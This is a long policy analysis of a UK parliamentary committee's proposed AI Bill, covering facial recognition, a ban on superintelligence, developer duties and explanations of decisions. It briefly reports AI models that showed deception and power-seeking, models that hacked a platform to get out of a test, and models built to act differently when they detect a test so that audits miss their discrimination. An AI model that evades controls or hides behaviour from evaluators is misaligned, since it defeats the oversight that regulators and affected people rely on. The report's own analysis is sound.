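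Police have expanded their use of live facial recognition. The Met tested fixed cameras in Croydon from October 2025, and in June 2026 it was preparing to use the technology in the West End and Soho. Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026) reports that critics accused the force of "rushing ahead" without regulation. Scotland's government wants to establish that police use is lawful before it begins, according to Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* (2026).

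### What the government proposes

On 4 November 2026 the government said it would legislate on the use of biometrics in law enforcement. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises specific powers and duties for police and other public bodies, and a new independent oversight body. The rules would be part of the Police Reform Bill, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026), so they would not depend on the Committee's AI Bill.

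The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) says the technology would need independent testing for bias by age, sex and race. The oversight body could seek a court injunction against a police force that broke the rules. Police would have one statutory code, and businesses that use facial recognition against crime would have another.

Police could use the technology only when they believe that wanted people "could be present in an area". This seems to respond to the Bridges judgment, but it may not restrict much, because a wanted person could be present in almost any busy town centre. Policing minister Sarah Jones said she would not expect police to use it for an unpaid parking fine, according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*. The announcement does not specify which offences would be serious enough.

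William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, oversees police use of both technologies. He supports legislation but noticed the same gap. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asked how the government would measure necessity and proportionality, and whether the new body would have enough resources.

### A ban, a statutory code or wider use?

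Privacy groups call live facial recognition cameras "an indiscriminate tool", TechRadar reports. The Met made 962 arrests using them in the year to September 2025, about one for every 3,300 faces scanned. Everyone else had their face checked without being suspected of anything. Better accuracy does not resolve this objection and might strengthen it, because an accurate network of cameras could follow people around a city. Webster expects the technology to spread to body-worn cameras and drones. Javier Ruiz Diaz of Amnesty warned the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the UK might become "a dumping ground" for technology that nearby countries do not allow.

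Supporters of wider use point to the arrests, which included people wanted for rape and domestic abuse. Sir Mark Rowley, the Met's commissioner, argues that policing will fail unless the police can use technology to keep up with criminals, according to Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026). The Croydon cameras led to 173 arrests in six months, and the Met reported that crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the previous year. The arrests are good evidence that the cameras find wanted people, but the fall in crime is much weaker evidence that they reduce crime, because the Home Office gives no comparison with similar places without cameras.

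Correct matches can be intrusive too. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. Some people will think public safety justifies the other 79 stops, while others will object that those people had done nothing wrong that day.

Between these positions, the ICO's *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation* (2026) supports police use that is lawful, proportionate and transparent. Gikay's *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework* (2026) recommends putting the general rules and main safeguards in an Act, and the detailed rules in secondary legislation, which ministers can update more easily. Digital rights groups have sent the Home Office their list of minimum protections, according to Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026).

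Public opinion also seems to favour limits over a ban. In a Home Office survey of 3,920 adults in England and Wales, 59% said using live facial recognition against crime was always or usually acceptable, and 8% said it never was. Support varied by offence, from 89% for murder to 56% for antisocial behaviour.

The EU's rule is close to what many of those people seem to want. It generally prohibits police from using live facial recognition, but lets member states allow it for a few serious purposes. A court or independent authority must normally approve each use first. The police's use of the Croydon cameras would probably have been illegal under this rule, because a superintendent authorised it and the police were looking for people wanted for a wide range of offences. If the Committee wants the same result, it will have to say so instead of using the word "inappropriate", and ministers will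 have to accept fewer arrests.

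## Would the Committee ban artificial general intelligence?

The Joint Committee on Human Rights would ban at least the most dangerous forms of artificial general intelligence. Its recommendation on emotional inference and profiling also covers the "development and provision of very powerful AI systems" that risk widespread and very serious harm. The recommendation gives artificial general intelligence and artificial superintelligence as examples, according to Rijo. The wording most naturally means that a system would have to be both powerful and dangerous to be banned. Alex Sobel, the Committee's chair, has separately introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, which the government does not support.

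### What the terms mean

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. OpenAI's charter defines it more strictly as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Artificial superintelligence* usually means AI that is far better than the best human experts at nearly everything. A chess program that beats every human player is neither, because it can only play chess.

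Two people can agree about what a model can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI. One may call it AGI because it can write software, analyse contracts and summarise medical research. The other may say it isn't because, on long projects, it makes mistakes that a competent employee would not.

### Power, risk or both?

Suppose a laboratory builds a model that matches human experts in every field, and its safety controls work. The model would be illegal if the ban depends on power alone, but the laboratory could argue that it is legal if the ban also depends on risk. The Committee's wording supports that argument, because it refers to powerful systems "which risk causing" serious harm, which seems to exclude those that do not. But the Committee may have assumed that every AGI carries such a risk.

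A second model might know little about law or medicine but be very good at breaking into computers and copying itself. It would not be AGI, but the ban could still apply to it because the Committee names AGI only as an example. A regulator would have to decide that such a specialised model was "very powerful".

The Committee counts "the capacity to evade effective human control" among the dangers. A system can have this capacity without using it, so a regulator could act before the system escapes. Whether any existing model has it depends on what "effective" means. The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face evaded one set of controls, so the ban could already apply to them if getting out of a test is enough, but it probably would not if the system must be one that nobody can stop. The harm must also be widespread, and an attack on one company's platform may not be enough.

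The ban would apply to development, so a company could break it before anyone used the system. Developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, so a developer might start work on a lawful model and finish with a prohibited one. The public consultation on the list of bans would be a chance to settle when the offence begins. EU law offers no precedent, since the AI Act does not ban AGI.

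### Where the proposal came from

The Joint Committee on Human Rights considered the danger of losing control of AI from early in its inquiry. Alton (2025), in *Joint Committee on Human Rights Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, said he had quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking's and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's warnings about existential threats while chairing a hearing. The Committee also questioned Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist known for arguing that people will not be able to control superintelligence.

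Iulian Serban directs research at LawZero, a non-profit that the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio founded. He told the Committee in January 2026 that nobody fully understands large language models or can predict what they will do. He said that models had shown deception and power-seeking behaviour, and that if left unchecked they could have catastrophic consequences, including deaths. He compared developers' safety fixes to patching an infinitely large leaking roof with duct tape, because nobody can anticipate everything a model might say or do.

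Serban's suggested remedies included whistleblower protection and independent audits with full access to models and their training data. LawZero is building an AI system that is supposed to have no goals of its own, and hopes to develop it into a frontier system. A ban based on capability alone might outlaw that project. Serban's evidence therefore supports the Committee's concern about control more than it supports a ban on all very capable AI.

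Kay Firth-Butterfield of Good Tech Advisory, who appeared beside Serban, suggested that compulsory insurance might be the fastest way to slow AI down. Insurers would have to price the risk, and a developer that could not get cover could not sell its product.

Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative peer, opened a Lords debate in January 2026 by citing a similar warning from the head of MI5, who had described possible future risks from autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control" (Hansard text on Parallel Parliament, 2026). The Committee's phrase about evading control is very close to this.

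The ban on AGI is a small part of the Committee's report. The summary calls for a ban on "the most dangerous uses of AI" but does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Judging by its contents list, the report has only about a page on prohibitions of every kind. The Committee heard much more about discrimination, privacy and remedies.

### The duty to protect life

The recommendation refers to "very serious human rights risks" without specifying a right. If a system could kill large numbers of people, the most relevant right is the right to life in Article 2 of the Convention. Article 2 restricts killing by the state and requires the state to take reasonable steps to protect people's lives from others, including private companies.

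In *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had violated Article 2 over a methane explosion at a rubbish tip that killed 39 people living nearby. Experts had warned the authorities about the danger two years earlier. The court said that states must regulate dangerous activities, including by licensing and supervising them.

The judgment is a good argument for acting on credible warnings before a disaster, but a weaker one for a ban, because the court usually lets states choose how to protect life. The Turkish authorities also knew of a specific danger at a specific place, whereas experts disagree about when anyone will build superintelligence and whether people could control it. A government could reasonably argue that compulsory testing and licensing would fulfil its duty.

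### Sobel's bill

Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill on 8 September 2026, the day before the Committee agreed its report. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech in favour of a new law. Ten members attended the meeting that adopted the report, so the timing does not show that Sobel was responsible for its wording on AGI.

The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). ControlAI's earlier draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, may differ in detail from the text Sobel introduced. It defines a superintelligent system as one that can seriously damage UK security because it can defeat or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The draft does not compare AI with human intelligence.

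Anyone who intentionally or recklessly developed such a system could go to prison for life. A company could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. The court would also normally have to order the model destroyed.

The draft also restricts three kinds of *precursor*, or step towards superintelligence:

- **Resources**, starting with computing power for AI. The Home Secretary could require large suppliers to keep a register of their customers. All suppliers would have to report suspected offences.
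- **Skills** that a model can exercise without meaningful human direction. These are hacking, manipulating people into seriously harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. Developers would have to take precautions against improving them.
- **Accelerants**, starting with automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of designing and training other AI systems. Doing this intentionally would carry the same penalties as developing superintelligence.

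These restrictions would affect today's developers long before anyone built superintelligence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that the company aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Under the draft, a company pursuing that aim in London could be committing a crime unless a person approved the objectives and methods before each important stage.

Under the draft, inspectors could test a company's models without letting the company watch. The Home Secretary could order a developer to stop an activity for up to six months at a time, even if the developer had not broken the law. The Committee wants an independent regulator to oversee AI, but the draft gives these powers to a minister, who could delegate them to a public body.

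### The letter and the government's refusal

More than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, on 11 September asking him to support the bill. *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026) reports that they included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The signatories came from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats, the SNP and other groups. They also wanted Burnham to use the UK's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement.

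Sobel claimed a larger number in an article for PoliticsHome, a coalition of over 125 parliamentarians. They supported ControlAI's general call for binding rules on the most powerful AI, but had not necessarily all endorsed his bill.

The government said the bill was not the right approach, Stan reports. It had taken a similar line in February, when it told the Lords it would legislate "where necessary" but without stifling innovation, according to Westminster Brief (2026). In the same exchange, Lord Leong, speaking for the government, said some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, Parallel Parliament reports. Ministers therefore accept that superintelligence could matter for national security, but not that a ban should follow. Burnham returned to the subject of human control in a statement on 30 November.

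The Commons listed the bill's second reading, the first debate on its principles, for Friday 13 November. It is unconfirmed whether MPs reached the bill that day. Ten Minute Rule bills usually wait behind other private members' bills, and when time runs out a single MP can block one by calling out "Object". Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that private members' bills very rarely become law. MPs often use them to draw attention to an issue, and Sobel had some success in this. The Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake was due to call for similar restrictions in a Commons debate in late October, according to *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026).

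### Could a ban work?

Opponents can fairly object that Parliament would be banning something with no agreed definition. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the terms researchers use, found that many have no clear boundaries and that people often use them interchangeably. Even supporters of a ban define superintelligence differently. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed an American ban on any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could destroy or disempower humanity (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). A harmless AI that excels at mathematics might be illegal under the first half of that definition but legal under ControlAI's.

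In reply, ControlAI in effect defines superintelligence by the danger it poses rather than by its intelligence. This is more practical, but the definition is still loose. If a criminal gang used a hacking tool to disable police computers across the country, the tool could count as superintelligence even though people were directing it. This is a serious weakness for an offence that carries a life sentence, because Article 7 of the Convention requires criminal law to be clear enough for people to know what it forbids.

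It would also be difficult to check whether developers were obeying the ban. Inspectors cannot tell from outside a data centre what a company is training, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Supporters answer that training the most powerful models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which are much easier to track than software. Tracking chips is a reasonable way to monitor the largest companies, but it would become less reliable if better training methods let developers get the same results with fewer chips.

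Most leading developers are based in the United States or China. ControlAI's draft would not punish anyone for work done wholly outside the UK, so OpenAI could build superintelligence in Texas without breaking it. Google DeepMind, based in London, could break the law by designing a model there and training it in an American data centre. It might respond by moving its researchers abroad. The Committee's ban on "provision" could stop a foreign company from offering a prohibited system in the UK, but it would not protect people in the UK from a system that escaped in another country.

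Supporters accept that a national ban is not enough, and the draft would require the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide one. The UK would have to host or co-host a ministerial meeting on it every six months. But a treaty would need US participation, and Cappelletti reports that the Sanders bill is unlikely to pass Congress. A British ban might help to start negotiations, but until they succeeded it would mainly restrict companies working in Britain.

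Such a law would also prevent some useful work. A model that gets better at finding security flaws can help a hospital fix them or a criminal exploit them, and a model that designs medicines may also become better at designing poisons. Under the draft, a developer of superintelligence could not use good intentions as a defence. ControlAI answers that precautions must be proportionate to the risk, and that ministers must explain why the precautions go no further than necessary. This would probably protect ordinary medical software. It would offer less protection to a company building a general-purpose model for scientific research, because the model's most valuable abilities might be the ones the company was legally barred from improving.

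## What would AI developers and deployers have to do?

Under the AI Bill that the Joint Committee on Human Rights wants, an organisation's duties would depend on how much its AI system threatened human rights and on the organisation's role in making or using it. The seller of a party-planning app would have few duties. A firm would need approval before selling high-risk software, and the software's developers and deployers would all have to look for risks and prevent them. The scheme would probably do more to prevent biased hiring software from discriminating against job applicants than to change whom a rejected applicant can sue.

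### Light rules for low-risk uses

According to Rijo, the Committee gives planning social events, shopping and simple administrative tasks as examples of low-risk uses of AI. Legal requirements for these uses would be light, and would become "proportionately more demanding" as the risk rose. The Committee also says in its press release that the law should not place unjustified burdens on businesses.

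A regulator could not judge a product's risk from its type alone. Shopping is one of the low-risk examples, but a shopping app that manipulates its customers might break the proposed ban on subliminal techniques. Software that sorts job applications does a simple administrative task if it sorts them by date, but it affects who gets an interview if it sorts them by merit.

The Committee would put broad principles in the Act and leave the detail to codes of practice, which are quicker to update. In her evidence, Ellen Lefley of JUSTICE recommended a similar division. She cited the Police and Criminal Evidence Act as a precedent, which contains the main rules on police powers and has codes explaining matters such as how officers should conduct interviews.

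In recruitment, the Act might require developers to take reasonable steps to prevent discrimination, and a code might specify which tests to run and which results should cause concern. Suppose a tool shortlists 30% of men and 18% of women, so the women's rate is 60% of the men's. A rule of thumb that American regulators adopted in 1978 treats anything below 80% as a sign of possible discrimination. British equality law has no such figure, so whoever wrote the code would have to decide whether to set one.

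Parliament would have to decide what legal force the codes have. It could require developers to obey them, or it could follow the 1984 Act, under which a police officer's breach of a code is not in itself an offence but a court can take it into account. Lefley also warned that leaving so much out of primary legislation might create a democratic deficit. For police use of AI, JUSTICE had proposed a permanent way for the public to take part, such as a citizens' assembly.

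Louise Hooper, the barrister who appeared beside Lefley, objected that with a risk-based approach "you are regulating backwards". She said lawmakers regulate the uses they know to be risky, then wait for the next ones to cause harm. She thought a rights-based approach might work better. Her criticism applies mainly to a fixed list of high-risk uses, and less to a duty to look for risks, because such a duty can make developers search for harms that nobody has listed.

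### What prior approval would mean

The Committee wants systems that pose a high risk to human rights to be approved before anyone provides or deploys them. The EU does not generally require this. The Global Legal Post's *European Union* lists "self-certification" among the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. A developer of recruitment software, for example, checks its own product against the law, signs a declaration that it complies and can then sell it. An outside body has to check some other products, including many medical devices that use AI. If the Committee means that a regulator must agree to each release, its scheme would be stricter than the EU's for most high-risk systems.

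The UK has already chosen to require prior approval for one kind of AI, self-driving cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government is bringing into force in stages, a car must be authorised before it can legally drive itself on the road. A company must take responsibility for how the car drives itself, and the person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for it. The Committee wants to move responsibility from users to companies in much the same way for AI generally.

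Recruitment software would be harder to approve than a self-driving car. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a standard most people can understand. People disagree about what makes a shortlist fair, and a human recruiter who discriminates would be a poor standard for the software to match.

The words "provided or deployed" also leave open whether a regulator would approve a product once or examine each customer's use of it. If 1,000 employers buy the same recruitment tool, approving it once would be far cheaper, but the regulator might miss an employer who used it for an unsuitable job. A sensible compromise would be to approve the product for stated purposes and require a new application from anyone who wanted to use it for something else.

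Software also changes after approval. The recruitment firm might update its scoring every month, and the company behind the foundation model might replace the model. The EU requires a new assessment after a *substantial modification*, but exempts changes that the developer planned and assessed at the start. Without a similar rule, a British regulator would have to either approve thousands of minor updates or let a product gradually become different from the version it had tested.

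### Human rights due diligence

The idea of human rights due diligence comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The Principles are not a treaty, and a company that ignores them faces no fine. They ask companies to do four things:

- identify the harm that their activities cause or could cause to people's rights, partly by consulting those people
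- prevent or reduce the harm, which means giving someone the authority and money to act
- track whether these measures work
- account for what they have done, particularly to the people affected.

A company has to repeat the process as its products and circumstances change. It also has to consider the danger to other people, whereas an ordinary business risk assessment may cover only the danger to the company. Under the Principles, the severity of a harm depends on its gravity, the number of people it affects and how far it can be put right.

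A company's response should then depend on its connection to the harm. If it *causes* the harm, it should stop doing so and provide a remedy. If it *contributes* to the harm, it should end its own part, use its influence over the others involved and help to provide a remedy. If it has not contributed but is *directly linked* to the harm through a product or business partner, it should use what influence it has, but the Principles do not expect it to provide the remedy itself.

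The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Implementing human rights due diligence* describes this as a clear approach for dividing responsibilities along the value chain. The approach is less clear for foundation models. If a recruitment firm builds a biased product on an American company's model, the American company might only be linked to the discrimination. But if the American company did nothing despite knowing that the model gave women's CVs lower scores, it would be easier to argue that it had contributed to the discrimination.

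Companies have had over a decade to adopt the Principles voluntarily. In 2025 a UN working group found that businesses were largely buying and deploying AI without human rights due diligence, according to GoodCorporation's *AI and human rights due dilligence*. That year, the UN human rights office called for AI legislation that includes such due diligence. It has since published a report urging states to use due diligence throughout the AI lifecycle, especially for high-risk public and military uses, according to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*.

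The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants due diligence to be a legal duty for everyone in the AI supply chain. They would have to do what is needed "to prevent an unacceptable risk to human rights", with requirements that vary by role and by the gravity of the risk. Compliance would depend on a company's conduct, so a developer could break the law by failing to test its product, even before any harm occurred, but could comply if it tested properly and the product later harmed someone.

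The Committee made a similar proposal in a 2025 report on forced labour, which recommended compulsory human rights due diligence for businesses trading in the UK, with lighter requirements for small and medium-sized firms and penalties based on turnover. Linklaters' *Joint Committee on Human Rights publishes report on forced labour* notes that the Committee acknowledged how hard it is for companies to reach suppliers beyond the first tier. An employer that buys recruitment software has the same difficulty, because it deals with the recruitment firm and may have no contact with the company that trained the model.

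### How the EU divides the work

The EU's AI Act places the most duties on the *provider* of a high-risk system, usually its developer. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, examine the training data for bias, and keep technical documentation. It must design the system so that people can oversee it, and give deployers instructions that explain its limits. After the sale, it must monitor how the system performs and report serious incidents.

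A deployer has fewer duties. It must follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, keep its automatic logs and make sure any data it controls suits the system's purpose. An employer must also tell its workers before using a high-risk system on them. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system or puts its own name on it takes on the provider's duties. The Committee also wants duties for anyone who amends a system.

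Some deployers also have to do a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before they use a high-risk system. They must describe how they will use it, who might be affected, what could go wrong, and how they would oversee it and handle complaints. This duty covers public authorities and organisations that assess people's creditworthiness or set insurance prices, according to a commentary on the Act, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. A supermarket that screens CVs would not normally have to do this assessment. The Committee's duty would be wider and apply to every deployer of a high-risk system.

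Developers of general-purpose models have to give technical information to firms that build products with those models. Hooper told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the Act does "reasonably well" at setting out what producers and deployers must each do and how they should interact. She wanted UK legislation to settle who is responsible and who has to insure against the risk.

EU law and the UN Principles overlap considerably. OECD guidance on AI due diligence matches its steps to the AI Act's articles on risk and quality management. But EU law gives developers a list of requirements to check their work against, which makes compliance easier to prove. The UN approach is more open-ended and might catch a harm that the list leaves out, though a court would find it harder to decide when a company had done enough.

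### A CV-screening tool from model to rejection

Suppose the British recruitment firm's software, which the supermarket uses to score CVs from 0 to 100, runs on an American company's foundation model. A woman who ran a shop and then spent five years caring for her children applies to manage a branch. She scores 58 and is rejected.

Her rejection could have several causes. The foundation model may have given her a low score because it learned from its training data to associate managers with men. The recruitment firm may have told the model to deduct points for gaps in employment, which women are more likely to have. Or the supermarket may have treated a score meant only as a guide as final, rejecting everyone below 70 without reading their CVs.

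The Committee says responsibility should lie with "those who are best able" to prevent harm, and who that is here depends on the cause. The American company can best correct the model, the recruitment firm can best change its scoring instructions, and only the supermarket can make its managers read the CVs. In 1970, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi similarly proposed placing the cost of accidents on whoever could avoid them most cheaply. If the law gave the whole duty to one of the three, the others would have less reason to prevent their own mistakes, a problem the Committee's graded duties would avoid.

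The table lists the main duties that would apply before the supermarket uses the product. The Committee's press release does not apply the scheme to recruitment, so entries marked "inferred" are based on the Committee's general recommendations and on EU law, which treats CV-sorting software as high-risk.

| | Present UK law | The Committee's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| American model company | Data protection law where it applies; no general duty to test the model for bias in recruitment | Due diligence suited to its role. Inferred: test for foreseeable bias, explain the model's limits and help customers investigate faults |
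| British recruitment firm | Data protection duties, which are heavier if it decides why and how to use applicants' data | Due diligence, and approval before providing a high-risk system. Inferred: CV screening is high-risk, and the firm must test its scoring and monitor the results |
| Supermarket | Must not discriminate; must assess high risks to applicants' data and protect people from fully automated decisions | Due diligence as a deployer. Inferred: check that the product suits the job, train managers, watch who is rejected and report faults |

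William Malcolm of the ICO told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the regulator's remit covers personal data anywhere in the AI supply chain. A firm's duties under the UK GDPR depend on its role. A *controller* decides why and how to use personal data, while a *processor* handles it on the controller's instructions. A recruitment firm that only scores CVs for the supermarket is often a processor. If it also keeps the CVs to improve its own product, it is a controller for that purpose and must assess the risks, keep records and respond when applicants exercise their rights.

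The ICO audited developers of recruitment tools and found that several had wrongly called themselves processors, according to A&O Shearman's *UK ICO makes recommendations on AI in recruitment*. The ICO made almost 300 recommendations. Many of the developers' risk assessments lacked a detailed map of how data moved through the system and did not cover whether less personal information would be enough, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *AI in recruitment* (2026).

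The supermarket has clearer instructions about bias. The ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026) expects employers that automate recruitment decisions to test regularly for biased results, but it treats asking developers about their own bias tests as good practice only. DSIT's government guidance, *Responsible AI in Recruitment*, also recommends bias audits and performance tests at stages from before purchase to live use. The proposal would make testing a legal duty for the recruitment firm as well.

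### Where the rejected applicant's claim would land

At present she would take the supermarket to an employment tribunal, and she would probably still do so under the proposal. The press release calls for "avenues of redress" but does not say she could sue a developer for failing in its due diligence. UK courts do not normally award damages for breach of a statutory duty unless Parliament intended individuals to be able to sue, so the AI Bill would have to create that right.

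Her evidence could be much better, however. Suppose the recruitment firm had to test its product and found that people with career breaks scored 15 points lower on average. If a tribunal ordered the firm to disclose those results, they would strongly support her claim of indirect discrimination. They might even help her against the firm itself, because it could hardly claim not to know about the problem if it sold the product after seeing them. This is an inference about how tribunals would treat the records, but the law firm Stevens & Bolton similarly expects testing, oversight and record-keeping to matter more in future disputes about AI.

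The supermarket could use the same records to recover its losses from the recruitment firm, but only as far as their contract allowed. A due diligence duty would not change this unless the AI Bill also restricted the terms of such contracts.

Prior approval could make her case harder in one respect. An employer can defend itself against a claim of indirect discrimination by showing that its practice was a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, and the supermarket might argue that it reasonably relied on an approved product. The Bill could rule out this argument by stating that approval is no defence to a discrimination claim.

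In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed a rejected job applicant, Derek Mobley, to continue a discrimination claim directly against the software company Workday, because it might have acted as the employers' agent. A British tribunal would likewise have to decide whether the software supplier was the employer's agent.

### Who decides what is high-risk?

The press release says that the new regime would classify levels of risk, but not whether Parliament, a regulator or the developer would classify each product. The EU combines a list set in law with self-assessment. Recruitment is on the list, but a developer can conclude that its product poses no significant risk because it does only a narrow task, such as removing duplicate applications. This exception does not cover systems that profile people, so the firm in the example could not use it.

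The ICO's research suggests that organisations are poor judges of their own legal position. *Recruitment rewired* examined whether employers were making recruitment decisions with no meaningful human involvement, which triggers extra legal protections. According to its *Introduction*, the ICO contacted 37 employers, most of which thought those rules were unlikely to apply to them. The ICO concluded that 16 were probably making such decisions, which shows that an employer can misclassify itself in good faith. The study doesn't measure how common the practice is, because the ICO deliberately chose employers that seemed likely to use automated tools.

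The category can depend on how the deployer uses the tool. The ICO warned that employers sometimes use tools to make decisions when the developers designed them only to support decisions. A recruitment firm might therefore classify its product correctly for its intended use, but the supermarket might use it in a way that puts it in a different category.

ECNL's *Evaluating the Risk of AI Systems to Human Rights* (2021) recommended basing the classification on a human rights impact assessment and choosing the higher level when the risk is uncertain. Choosing the higher level would protect applicants better than letting firms choose the lower one, but it would also send more harmless products for approval. In its evidence to the Committee's inquiry, ECNL called for an independent agency to assess risks continuously. A legal list of high-risk uses, which an agency could extend and check, would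 give firms more certainty than assessing each product from scratch.

### General-purpose and open-weight models

The developer of a foundation model cannot predict every way people will use it. The Ada Lovelace Institute says that these models make it harder to allocate responsibility, and recommends that regulators require important information to flow along the supply chain.

Developers can still be expected to consider obvious uses. Employers already use AI to screen CVs, so an American company could reasonably test whether changing only the name on a CV changes the score, but it could not reasonably foresee that one British firm would deduct points for career breaks. Due diligence could therefore require the company to test for common uses, explain what it had not tested, and investigate problems that customers reported.

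The company might instead forbid customers to use the model for recruitment. That would be an easy way to avoid the duty if the ban existed only in its terms of service. A regulator would need to check whether the company enforced the ban, which the company could do for customers that use the model through its own servers.

A developer has much less control over an *open-weight* model, whose trained numerical settings anyone can download and run. If the recruitment firm keeps a copy on its own computers, the developer cannot see what the firm does with it or take it back. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee described such models as easy to adopt and difficult to control once released, and listed insufficient safeguards for "irreversible release" among the gaps in UK protection. Prior approval of a model would come too late if the developer had already published it abroad.

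This matters less than it might seem for CV screening, because the recruitment firm would still need approval for its own product and is well placed to test a model that it can inspect and that nobody else can change without warning. EU law similarly exempts many open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties, but a firm that builds a high-risk system with one must still meet the high-risk requirements. However, the British firm would face a heavy burden if the original developer had published little about the training data.

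Requiring approval for finished products would do little to stop someone who downloads a model to make sexual images of a neighbour, because that person would not apply for approval. Protection would have to come mainly from checks before the model is released and from criminal law against the misuse.

### What approval would cost a small firm

The press release gives no estimate of the cost. The nearest figures come from the EU, where the European Commission estimated in 2021 that complying with its rules for high-risk systems would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average system worth about €170,000. Verification could add another €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to about 5% to 9% of the system's value.

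A study for the Commission estimated a much larger cost for firms without a quality management system, the written procedures a company uses to check its own work. Setting one up could cost €193,000 to €330,000. For a recruitment firm with ten customers, the lower figure would be €19,300 per customer, most of the £20,000 annual fee in the earlier example. A firm with 500 customers would need to recover only €386 from each. The estimates predate the final Act and would not transfer exactly to the UK, but they show why fixed costs favour large firms. A regulator's fee and months of waiting for approval would add to those costs.

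The Committee could reduce the burden with lighter requirements for small firms, as it proposed for forced labour. Participants at a workshop held by techUK, a trade association for technology companies, supported a minimum form of due diligence that organisations of any size could use, according to Wired-Gov. They also favoured certifying products separately from the organisations that make them. An employer could then buy a certified product without repeating all the developer's tests.

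A firm's size is a poor guide to the harm it can do. The UN Principles apply to companies of every size and expect more of a small company if its potential effect on people is severe. A recruitment firm with ten staff could score a million applications a year, and exempting it because of its size would leave those applicants without the protection the Committee wants for them.

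## What would people be told about AI decisions, and how could they challenge them?

The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants organisations to tell people when AI affects them, and wants tighter rules on decisions that software makes alone. But since February 2026, UK law has given organisations more freedom to automate important decisions, provided that they explain the decisions and let people challenge them. These safeguards do not apply when a person takes a meaningful part in the decision, so their scope depends on what counts as "meaningful".

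### The proposed transparency duties

Everyone who develops or deploys AI would have transparency duties throughout the AI lifecycle. An organisation whose system significantly affects individuals, groups or communities would also have to say when it is using AI and, according to Rijo, give a "full and comprehensible explanation of what it is being used for".

In the recruitment example, the shop manager scored 58 out of 100, below the supermarket's cut-off of 70. On that wording, the supermarket would have to tell her that software scores CVs and that the scores decide who gets an interview, but not why she scored 58. The Joint Committee on Human Rights uses slightly broader wording in its press release, where it says organisations should state "when AI systems are being used and how". An AI Bill would have to specify whether "how" includes the reasons for a particular result.

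The mention of groups and communities goes beyond data protection law, which gives rights to the individuals whose data an organisation uses. If software sends more police patrols to one estate, that affects everyone who lives there, including people whose data the police never held.

### Notice, explanation and reasons

The shop manager could receive three kinds of information, and an opaque model makes some of them much harder to provide than others.

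| Information | What she might read | Can the supermarket supply it for an opaque model? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | "We use AI to score CVs" | Yes, without any technical knowledge |
| Explanation of the system | What data the software uses, what the cut-off is, and how men and women score on average | Mostly, but not a full account of the model's internal workings |
| Reasons for one decision | "You lost 15 points for a five-year career gap" | Partly, through estimates that can mislead |

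One way to estimate the reasons for a score is *feature attribution*, which divides the score among the pieces of information used to produce it. The software removes or replaces each piece in many combinations and averages the effect on the score. If a typical applicant scores 65, the method might add 6 points for the shop manager's experience and 2 for her qualifications, then subtract 15 for her career gap, giving 58.

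These estimates can hide discrimination. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated by race but behaved differently when they detected the artificial data that two popular attribution methods use, so the methods attributed the decisions to harmless features. Even an accurate attribution shows only what affected the score, not whether a career gap is a good reason to reject somebody. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes work by three researchers in Germany who similarly concluded that the most popular methods cannot show whether a decision was wrong.

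A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change that would have altered the result. The recruitment firm could run the CV again without the gap, get a score of 73 and tell the applicant that she would have had an interview. This is easier to understand, and nobody has to look inside the model. But another qualification might also have raised her score above 70, and the firm has a reason to give whichever true explanation is less embarrassing.

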